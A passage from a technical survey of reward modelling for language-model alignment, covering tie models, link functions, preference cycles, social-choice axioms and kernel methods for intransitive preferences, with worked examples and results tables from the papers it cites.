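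The triangle inequality rules out the 65% case. Bertrand and colleagues' game model also divides a difference in strength by a quantity that depends on the pair, but that quantity need not satisfy the inequality. With strengths of about 2.32, 0 and −2.32 and consistencies of about 0.37, 1 and 0.37, their model gives 70%, 70% and 65%. It still cannot represent a cycle if all the consistencies are positive.

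### Ties

Judges often find two responses equally good. Developers commonly discard such pairs or make the judge choose, but two older models treat a tie as a third outcome.

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold $\alpha$. With $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, A wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$, B wins with probability $\sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$, and the rest is the probability of a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the three outcomes proportional to

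$$e^{r_A} \text{ (A wins)}, \qquad e^{r_B} \text{ (B wins)}, \qquad 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}} \text{ (tie)},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. In both models, the response with the higher reward wins more often than it loses, so neither can represent a cycle.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set the parameters so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$. With their settings and a reward gap of 1, the models predict:

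| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.1% | | 26.9% |
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

If the developer discards the ties, A wins 73.1% of the remaining comparisons under Davidson's model, as in Bradley-Terry. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 81.3% of them, so fitting Bradley-Terry to them would give an estimated gap of 1.47 instead of 1.

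Making judges choose has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that judges follow Rao and Kupper's model and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. They prove that Bradley-Terry then underestimates every gap. In the example, A wins 68.3% of the time and the estimated gap is 0.77. Gaps close to zero shrink by a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. Forced choices of this kind follow a link of their own,

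$$F(\Delta) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta - \alpha) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta + \alpha),$$

so the mistake is simply a wrong link. Liu and colleagues correct for it in the training loss. They also report better fine-tuning when the model has access to ties, but language models supplied the tie labels, because the researchers had no suitable human data.

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. The versions with a tie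 outcome used the same pairs without that loss.

Ties also kept the policy closer to the reference policy, even in ordinary DPO. This makes sense because a tie implies that the two responses have equal rewards, so training should leave their relative probabilities unchanged from the reference policy.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, used Rao and Kupper's model in DPO and trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 comparisons, of which up to 30% were ties. A pair counted as a tie if GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO on similar data and on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. It also beat DPO on data without ties, so better use of ties cannot be the whole explanation. When the data contain only wins, the threshold acts as a margin, so the loss keeps pushing the two rewards apart for longer than DPO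 would.

### Rewards that are distributions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes Thurstone's idea of a fluctuating utility further by learning the whole distribution. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. To compare two responses, it treats their ratings as independent draws and computes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_s p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t),$$

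the probability that A draws the higher rating. Equal ratings count for neither side, so the formula leaves some probability for a tie. The distribution can have two peaks, which may help when some annotators love a response and others hate it.

Giving each response its own distribution of ratings allows cycles. Suppose A is equally likely to receive 2, 4 or 9, B to receive 1, 6 or 8, and C to receive 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations of ratings. Normal distributions cannot produce a cycle, whatever their spreads, but distributions of other shapes can. The cycles have to be mild. At most two of the three wins can happen in any one draw, so the three win rates can total at most 200%, which rules out a cycle with three rates of 70%. If the model reduces each distribution to one score, ranking responses by that score removes any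 cycle.

The best version, which has 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, while a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters averaged 68.6. The Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the four. The two started from different language models, so the gap between their averages does not measure the benefit of using distributions.

### Is the right ranking enough?

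Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward does this, a property they call order consistency. For example, if a developer generates 20 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gaps between rewards make no difference. They show that Bradley-Terry has this property and propose an alternative that uses ordinary binary classifiers. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups with six language models.

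Their argument covers a common use of reward models, but the wrong link can also produce the wrong order. In the previous section, Bradley-Terry reversed a consistent order because judges compared only some of the pairs. The same can happen when judges follow a scalar reward through a different link. Suppose the true link is linear, so each preference rate is 50% plus the reward gap, and the rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.40, 0.38, 0.20 and 0. Judges should prefer A to B 52% of the time. If the developer collects only comparisons of A with C, C with D, and B with D, the rates are 70%, 70% and 88%. Bradley-Terry fits all three exactly but predicts that judges prefer A to B only 43% of the time.

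RLHF uses the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Under the linear link, the reward gap between B and C is 2.25 times the gap between A and B. Under the logistic link it is 3.5 times as large, and under the Cauchy link 8.7 times. All three links rank the responses in the same order, but they give different values for how much reward the policy loses by writing C instead of B. Changing $\beta$ rescales every gap equally, so it can't change their ratio.

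### Nearly unanimous preferences

The choice of link matters most when preferences are close to unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli consider a model that has seen A against K and K against B, and has to predict A against B. Suppose A beats K 99% of the time and K beats B 2% of the time. If one training run learns 98.01% for the first rate and another learns 99.99%, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats B 50% of the time in one case and 99.5% in the other. (The paper gives the second figure as about 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

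They prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, strictly increasing, symmetric link that approaches 0 and 1. Some links are much worse than others, however. Suppose A beats K 99% of the time and K beats B 1% of the time, so that every link predicts 50% for A against B. If the first rate rises to 99.1%, the prediction becomes:

| Link | A beats B |
|---|---|
| Linear | 50.1% |
| Normal | 51.6% |
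| Logistic | 52.7% |
| Cauchy | 91.2% |

The Cauchy link came closer to the 75% in the running example than the normal and logistic links did, but here a change of a tenth of a percentage point moves its prediction by more than 40 points. Random guessing caps the rates at, say, 95%, but the same sensitivity then appears just below that cap.

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and there were no comparisons between the first and the third. The second animal's win rate against the third varied between datasets. The model's learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Some of the swings happened where the theory did not predict them. The researchers suspect that biases in the language model and difficulties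 in training caused this mismatch.

They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strongest preferences. They suggest that the fragility may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, but less so in a general-purpose model.

### Learning without knowing the link

A developer can also try to learn the link instead of choosing one. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes that judges follow an unknown link and an unknown scalar reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed distance from the reference policy. Because the distance is fixed, multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant does not change that policy, so the method does not have to recover their scale.

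Comparisons among three responses help to identify the link and the rewards together. A single pair is not enough, because a larger reward gap with a flatter link fits the same preference rate as a smaller gap with a steeper one. With three responses, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 75% of the time, the link must reach 75% at exactly twice the gap at which it reaches 70%. These rates contradict Bradley-Terry, and they help to identify the correct link. Kallus proves that sufficiently varied comparisons of three or more responses determine everything needed to learn the policy.

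He proposes three training methods, all of which use the rewards implied by the policy, as DPO does:

- PSPO alternates between two steps. It finds the non-decreasing curve that best relates the current reward gaps to the judges' choices, and then updates the policy with that curve held fixed.
- OSPO estimates the win rate at each gap by averaging over comparisons with similar gaps. Its design makes small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
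- RSPO does not estimate a curve. It compares one comparison with another and trains the policy so that pairs in which the first response won have larger gaps than pairs in which it lost.

Kallus tested these methods on artificial data with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the true link was logistic. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO got worse, while OSPO did best throughout. The practical version of RSPO also got worse because it uses a logistic loss. PSPO stayed steady at a lower level.

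A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 5,000 prompts and treated another model's scores as the true reward. The wrong link again hurt DPO most. RSPO was the most stable of the new methods. Kallus repeated this test only four times and advises interpreting the results qualitatively.

The links in these tests are the forced-choice curves from the discussion of ties, which describe judges who choose at random when two responses seem too similar to tell apart. At the most extreme setting in the artificial data, such judges would see two equally good responses as tied 99.5% of the time, compared with the 50% that Chen and colleagues assumed. The results show that a badly wrong link can harm DPO, but human judges may depart from the logistic curve much less than these links do.

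All three methods also assume that one link applies to every pair. If the noise varies from pair to pair, as in Thurstone's general model, there may be no single link that fits them all. Kallus considers a weaker assumption, only that the better response wins more than half the time. The data are then enough to determine which of two responses has the higher reward, but generally not by how much. A policy trained to agree with every such ordering can still differ from the best policy, although Kallus considers the trained policy valuable.

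*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) relies on this kind of ordering but applies it to whole policies. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and has a judge compare behaviour generated by the old and new versions. If most judgments favour the new version, it moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. It never converts a win rate into a reward gap, so it does not require a known link function.

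A majority vote can still pick the wrong policy. A policy that is slightly better on most attempts but much worse on a few may win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. To address this, the judge in Zhang and Ying's theory compares batches of attempts by their average quality. Larger batches make the vote more reliable, but people may find them hard to judge.

Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots with artificial judges that followed either a logistic or a linear link. The judges compared only one attempt from each policy. ZPG, an earlier algorithm of theirs, assumes a logistic link. The table gives the average final return, where higher is better.

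| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG was slightly ahead with the logistic judge and fell behind with the linear one, as the theory suggests. But evolution strategies, which keep whichever random variation the judge prefers and assume no link, also lost more than 400 points on Hopper with the linear judge. Some of the differences between columns may therefore come from how informative each judge's choices were, rather than from a mistaken assumption about the link. Sign-SZPO also needs new judgments at every update, so it cannot be run on comparisons collected in advance.

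## Do richer features help if the reward is still one number?

Richer features let a reward model distinguish more responses, which can make its predictions more accurate. They cannot help it fit a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the reward differences around the cycle still sum to zero.

The usual reward model, a language model with a small added layer, can be written as

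$$r(x,y) = g\big(\phi(x,y)\big).$$

The language model is the feature map $\phi$, which produces a vector, and the added layer, called the head, is $g$. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model used in *reward-lens* (2026), the vector has 4,096 entries and the head has one output.

Two responses with the same features must receive the same reward. Suppose the only feature were length, and responses A and B to the nervous speaker were equally long. The model would predict that judges choose A half the time, even if they choose it 73% of the time. Adding a feature for tone could correct this prediction.

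A linear head is more restrictive. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses whose single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward either rises or falls along this line, so the middle response always ranks between the other two, and only two of the six possible rankings are available. With $d$ features, a linear head can produce every ranking of up to $d+1$ responses, as long as their feature vectors are in general position (for instance, no three on one line). For 4,096 features the limit is 4,097 responses, which is plenty for one prompt, but the same head has to rank the responses to every prompt in the dataset.

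### Several objectives, one reward

Some reward models score each response on several named objectives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built one called ArmoRM, which has 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They first trained a linear layer to predict ratings on each objective. They then trained a small network to read the prompt and choose a weight for each objective, so that safety could count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for less in a maths problem. The final reward is

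$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} w_i(x)\, r_i(x,y),$$

where the weights are never negative and sum to one. (Before adding the scores up, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each, because most objectives favoured long answers.) The weights depend on the prompt but not on the responses, so each response still ends up with one number. Wang and colleagues trained the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss.

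The sum can discard information that matters for a comparison. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A judge who picks whichever response wins on more objectives prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Weighting the objectives equally gives all three responses the same reward. Other weights can rank the responses, but no choice of weights reproduces the cycle. The nine scores are enough to predict this judge's choices, but only if a model compares two responses on each objective before combining the results, as some models in the next section can.

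ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features scored 83.6. Most of the gain was on difficult chat prompts and reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so the response features were no richer, and the gain must have come from the new head and its training data, which included ratings as well as comparisons.

Researchers can also choose the weights by hand. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) generates training preferences from mixtures of two ArmoRM objectives at a time. A mixture of two scores is still a single score, so these preferences cannot contain a cycle either.

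### Splitting the loss in two

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that richer features improve the fit in one way and worsen it in another. The paper assumes that each annotator follows Bradley-Terry with their own rewards, and that the reward model learns from preference rates averaged across annotators. These averages need not follow Bradley-Terry.

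Let $\bar p$ be the pooled rate for a pair of responses and $\hat p$ the reward model's prediction. Let $\tilde p$ be the average pooled rate over all pairs that have the same features as this one. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

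The embedding loss comes from treating different pairs as the same, and the agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining distinctions onto a single reward scale. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair with the same features, so the agreement cost depends only on the average rate of those pairs.

Their example has three responses, each with two binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and C is (1, 1). Judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A model given only the first feature must assign A and C the same reward, because that feature is 1 for both. Adding the second feature lets the model assign all three different rewards, but no rewards fit the cycle.

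The table gives the losses for the best reward in each case, when all responses are equally likely.

| Features the model sees | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

With the first feature only, A and C count as one response. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so the average is 50%, which leaves no preference for the model to fit. With both features, the best fit to the cycle still predicts 50% for every pair. The predictions are the same in all three rows, so adding the second feature only moves the error from one column to the other.

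A low agreement cost therefore doesn't show that a model describes preferences well. A model with no features has an agreement cost of zero, because it represents all responses identically and predicts 50% for every pair.

### Can richer features make the fit worse?

In their argument, Dong and colleagues assume nested features, which means that after features are added, the model can still tell apart any pairs it could before. Going from the first ten entries of a vector to the first twenty satisfies this assumption, but replacing one language model with another may not.

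Under this assumption, extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because the head can ignore them and compute the same rewards as before. If the agreement loss of the best reward goes up, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much.

The paper's main theorem is a lower bound on the total:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e + \frac{\ell^2}{2}\,\bar P.$$

Here $e$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$. For a chosen margin $\delta$, $\bar P$ is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every average rate $\tilde p$ is at least $\tfrac12 + \delta$, with less weight on cycles that contain a nearly unanimous pair. The number $\ell$ is the log-odds of $\tfrac12 + \delta$.

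The first term follows from the standard inequality that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two rates is at least twice their squared difference. The second comes from turning the cycle sum into a minimum loss, much as in Wills and colleagues' lower bound.

As nested features become richer, $e$ can only stay the same or fall. Dong and colleagues also prove that

$$\bar P \;\ge\; \bar P_\infty - \frac{3e}{\delta^2},$$

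where $\bar P_\infty$ is a corresponding figure for cycles in the pooled rates themselves, with a margin of $2\delta$. The right-hand side rises as $e$ falls. However, a rising lower limit does not prove that $\bar P$ itself rises at every step, as they acknowledge, and it certainly does not prove that the total loss rises. In the three-response example, with $\delta = 1/6$, the theorem's bound is 0.037 when the model sees one feature and 0.012 when it sees both, while the true minimum stays at 0.038.

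The theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than $\tilde p$. This condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, excludes the best Bradley-Terry fit in the earlier 70%, 70% and 75% example, because that fit predicts 79% rather than 75% for the last pair.

They tested the theory on artificial preferences and three real datasets:

- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers turned into comparisons.
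- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot conversations.

The features for the real data came from two small pretrained language models. The researchers fitted one reward to each group of items with the same features and plotted both parts of the loss against the number of features. On all three datasets, adding features lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

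That last result does not follow from the theory, because the total cannot rise when the features are nested and the reward is fully fitted. Incomplete fitting or groupings that were not nested could explain it. In the DPO version of the test, a simpler explanation is that the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group instead of refitting them to the new features. In ordinary training, extra features can also cause overfitting, but that comes from limited data, and Dong and colleagues' split assumes that the pooled rates are known exactly.

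They also ask whether training the features and the reward together would find the best balance. In their model, each round multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\beta r}$ and then fits a new reward. They prove that the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, and in a ten-round test on artificial data the total loss increased. Their model omits the frozen reference policy that limits how far responses drift in the usual RLHF objective, so standard training may behave differently.

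### When a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

Limited features can cause a more surprising failure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are linear in fixed features. Each judge, or voter, has personal weights for the features and ranks all the responses by their weighted sum. Ge and colleagues test the fitted reward against two conditions from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting:

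- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers A to B, then A gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some linear reward can produce that ranking, then the fitted reward produces it.

They prove that Bradley-Terry fails both, as does a broad family of other convex losses, even when every voter supplies a complete ranking.

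Their construction begins with three responses, A, B and C. Two thirds of the voters rank them in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best Bradley-Terry rewards are evenly spaced, because the same share of voters prefers A to B as prefers B to C. With the features in the table, the rewards are evenly spaced only if the second feature has a weight of zero.

Next, we add a near-copy of each response. The copies of A and B keep the comparisons balanced. The copy of C, written C′, is shifted slightly from C in a direction that all the voters like.

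| Response | Features | Score for two thirds of voters, weights (1, 3) | Score for one third, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward, weights about (0.47, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Every voter prefers C′ to C. The larger group likes its second feature, and the smaller group likes its lower first feature. The fitted reward ignores the second feature and favours a higher first feature, so it puts C′ below C. This also violates majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the fitted reward does not reproduce it. (Ge and colleagues give the larger group weights of (1, 1), which would not produce the ranking they need. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a wrong value that can be corrected.)

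In this example, the model ranks C only slightly above C′. It predicts that voters choose C′ over C about 49.9% of the time, when in fact they always do. No amount of extra data from the same voters on the same pairs would correct this error.

Richer features help with Pareto optimality. If Bradley-Terry can give each response any reward, and voters compare all pairs equally often, it ranks responses by average win rate, as in the earlier three-player game. If every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher average, so the model ranks that pair correctly. Majority consistency can still fail, as it did in that game.

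Ge and colleagues also tried a loss that counts only which response the majority prefers in each pair. This loss satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that no rule for linear rewards that uses only this information can guarantee Pareto optimality. They therefore propose a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies both conditions, but it requires data on which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair. Getting that data takes several judgments of the same pair or a reliable estimate of them.

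### Larger models and better-balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why Bradley-Terry gets the unanimous pair wrong. When voters disagree, a large reward gap makes some of their choices very improbable under the model, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights small. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between responses with very different features influence these weights most. C and C′ are so similar that reversing them adds almost nothing to the loss.

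They also replace the linear reward with more flexible functions of the same features. For polynomials of any fixed degree $k$, they construct $k(k+1)+2$ responses on which the best fit still reverses a unanimous preference, so eight responses are enough for a quadratic reward. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, with a suitable limit on parameter size. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

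These results show that every model of fixed size fails on some set of responses, but that set can differ from model to model. For any particular finite set of responses with distinct features, a flexible enough reward function can give each response its own reward and avoid the problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy's other approach is to change the data. Each comparison is an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. They prove that if the arrows point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, a linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference, provided that at least two voters have different priorities. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each arrow before computing the loss. Balancing the directions is harder, especially with thousands of features, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, and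 even with balanced directions, a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference if the lengths vary.

Dong and colleagues describe this work as a way to enforce both axioms by reweighting, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency fails even with perfectly balanced data. They also question whether majority consistency is desirable. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, it requires the reward to follow the first group entirely, and a small change in the group sizes would make the reward follow the second group instead. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two groups.

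Hollender and Kraiczy's unanimity results may matter most when there are few voters, because large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. They therefore suggest treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Reversing a unanimous preference would then mean giving the higher reward to the response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

### Correcting individual responses

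Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and the comparisons as they are and add a correction, called slack, to each response:

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, \phi(c)\rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

The method finds the smallest total slack that satisfies both axioms while keeping the rewards in each pair at least $\eta$ apart. In the example with features 0, 1 and 2, adding slack to the middle response lets it rank first.

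The amount of slack is hard to interpret because it depends on the chosen gap $\eta$. Ranking the middle response first, the response at 2 second and the response at 0 last takes a total slack of $1.5\eta$, which the researcher can make as small as they like by reducing $\eta$. Some slack may also be necessary even when a linear reward could satisfy the axioms by itself, if $\eta$ is larger than the gaps that a linear reward can achieve.

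A new response has no slack, so only the linear part can score it. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements and 768 features, and counted how often the linear part reversed a preference.

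| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |

The same features can therefore support a much better ranking than Bradley-Terry finds. However, the paper counts reversals among the preferences used for fitting, so the table does not show how well each method would rank new statements. The slack methods also directly optimize agreement with majority preferences, while Bradley-Terry fits the rate at which people choose each statement. Where the majority preferences form a cycle, the slack methods drop enough of them to break it and exclude those from the count, so a score of 0% would not mean that the reward had represented a cycle.

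## What can a model represent if it scores the two responses together?

With suitable features, a model that scores the two responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles, but it needs more data. Language models that read both responses in one input also tend to change their answer when the responses are swapped, and ranking many responses with them takes many calls.

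The general form applies a link function to a weighted sum of features of the pair:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = F\big(w^\top \Phi(A,B)\big), \qquad \Phi(B,A) = -\Phi(A,B).$$

Here $\Phi(A,B)$ is a list of numbers that describe the pair, and $w$ contains a weight for each. The condition on the right makes the score skew-symmetric. Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues (2010), in *Learning intransitive reciprocal relations with kernel methods*, start from any function $\Psi$ of an ordered pair and subtract the swapped version:

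$$\Phi(A,B) = \Psi(A,B) - \Psi(B,A).$$

The choice of $\Psi$ determines which preferences the model can represent. If $\Psi(A,B)$ is just $\phi(A)$, the features of the first response, the score is $w^\top\phi(A) - w^\top\phi(B)$. This is a difference between two scalar rewards, so cycles are impossible. If $\Psi$ instead multiplies each feature of one response by each feature of the other, the pair features are

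$$\phi_i(A)\,\phi_j(B) - \phi_j(A)\,\phi_i(B),$$

and cycles become possible.

Other pair features can reproduce the cycle from the previous section, where a judge picks whichever response wins on more of three objectives. For each objective, the feature is +1 if the first response scores higher and −1 if it scores lower. With equal weights, the features sum to 1 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, so the model favors the first response in each pair, as the judge does.

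### A worked example with two features

Suppose the two features are warmth and detail, both measured relative to an average answer. Response A is warm, with features (1, 0). B is detailed, with features (0, 1). C is curt and brief, with features (−1, −1). Two features give only one product feature, warmth of the first times detail of the second, minus detail of the first times warmth of the second:

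- A against B: 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1
- B against C: 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) = 1
- C against A: (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1

With a weight of 0.85, each response beats the next 70% of the time, and the preferences form a cycle.

The same model can include an ordinary reward. If we add a third feature that always equals 1, its product with warmth is simply the difference in warmth. A weight of 0.65 on this difference and 0.20 on the original product fits the 70%, 70% and 75% rates that Bradley-Terry could not:

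| Pair | Difference in warmth | Product feature | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| B against C | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| A against C | 2 | −1 | 1.10 | 75% |

A model that uses products of features may still be unable to represent cycles. If warmth and detail were always positive, the single product feature would rank responses by their ratio of detail to warmth, so it could not produce a cycle. The cycle above depends on the responses' features lying in different directions from the average.

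The number of products also grows quickly with the number of features. A linear reward on the 4,096 features of the reward model in the previous section has 4,096 weights, but the same features form 8,386,560 distinct products, each needing its own weight.

### Kernel versions

Kernel methods use these features without computing them. A kernel is a function $k(A,C)$ that measures how similar two items are and equals the dot product of their feature vectors. The model predicts a new comparison from its similarity to past comparisons, so there can be infinitely many features.

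For product features, the similarity between a new pair (A, B) and a recorded pair (C, D) is, up to a constant factor,

$$k(A,C)\,k(B,D) - k(A,D)\,k(B,C).$$

For a scalar reward, it is

$$k(A,C) + k(B,D) - k(A,D) - k(B,C).$$

Suppose C beat D. Under the scalar version, this record raises the prediction for A over B whenever A resembles C, whatever B is. Under the product version, it does so only if B also resembles D. The product kernel can therefore represent a response that does well against some opponents and badly against others, but it needs more data because each record affects its predictions for fewer new pairs.

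In the workshop paper *From ranking to intransitive preference learning*, Pahikkala and colleagues tested the product kernel on simulated rock-paper-scissors players. They trained it on 1,000 games and predicted the win probabilities for 100 new players. When each player strongly favoured one move, the mean squared error was 0.00008, compared with 0.132 for a scalar model and 0.125 for always predicting 50%. This test suits the method unusually well, because the true win probability is a weighted sum of exactly the kernel's product features. When players chose almost at random, there was little to learn, and always predicting 50% worked best.

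The second test used simulated species, each with a strong point and a weak point. The species whose strong point was closer to its opponent's weak point won. After training on 1,000 contests, the product kernel predicted 85.0% of new contests correctly and the scalar kernel 61.5%.

### When the kernel can approximate any preferences

*A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (Waegeman, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2011) proves that the product kernel can approximate any continuous skew-symmetric score as closely as desired if the items lie in a compact space, such as a closed and bounded region of feature space, and the base kernel $k$ is universal. A universal kernel can approximate any continuous function of a single item. The widely used Gaussian kernel, whose similarity falls off smoothly with distance, is universal, but the linear kernel in the rock-paper-scissors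 test is not.

The proof first shows that ordinary products can approximate any continuous function of two items. Let $u$ be such an approximation to the true score $t$, and replace it with

$$\tfrac12\big(u(A,B) - u(B,A)\big).$$

This new function is skew-symmetric. Since $t$ is also skew-symmetric, the new error is at most the average of the original errors for the two orders, so it is no larger than the original worst error.

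*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) extends the result to unbounded feature spaces, for continuous scores that approach zero far from the origin. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so this version also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

Neither theorem establishes how many comparisons a good approximation requires, and Waegeman and colleagues point out that the available data may not be enough to find one. The features must also distinguish the responses, as they must for a scalar reward.

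The theorem also requires continuity, so it does not cover a judge who counts wins on each objective, since that judge can switch sides after a tiny change in one response. The product kernel can still approximate such a judge. In a simulation by Waegeman and colleagues, each species had ten attributes, and its chance of beating another was the share of attributes on which it was better. Trained on 1,200 pairs, the kernel had a mean squared error of 0.011 on new species, compared with 0.028 for always predicting the mean.

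### What the extra flexibility costs

Chau and colleagues compared the product kernel with a scalar Gaussian process and a logistic regression on four real datasets. They fitted the regression to the features of both items and included every comparison in both orders. This gives the two items opposite weights, so the regression amounts to Bradley-Terry with a linear reward. The table shows the percentage of held-out results that each method predicted correctly.

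| Data | Product kernel | Scalar Gaussian process | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 78 | 51 | 71 |
| Lizard contests | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| American football | 59 | 51 | 65 |
| Citations between papers | 74 | 66 | 62 |

Chau and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that inconsistent preferences are common. But on the chameleon data, the linear reward, which is also scalar, beat the scalar Gaussian process by 20 points, so most of the Gaussian process's shortfall there cannot come from using a scalar reward. The linear reward was the best method on the football data. The evidence for the product kernel is clearer in the citation data.

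In the simulations, the scalar process did better when a single reward explained all the preferences and the data covered few of the pairs. The extra flexibility to represent cyclic preferences is a disadvantage when the preferences contain no cycles.

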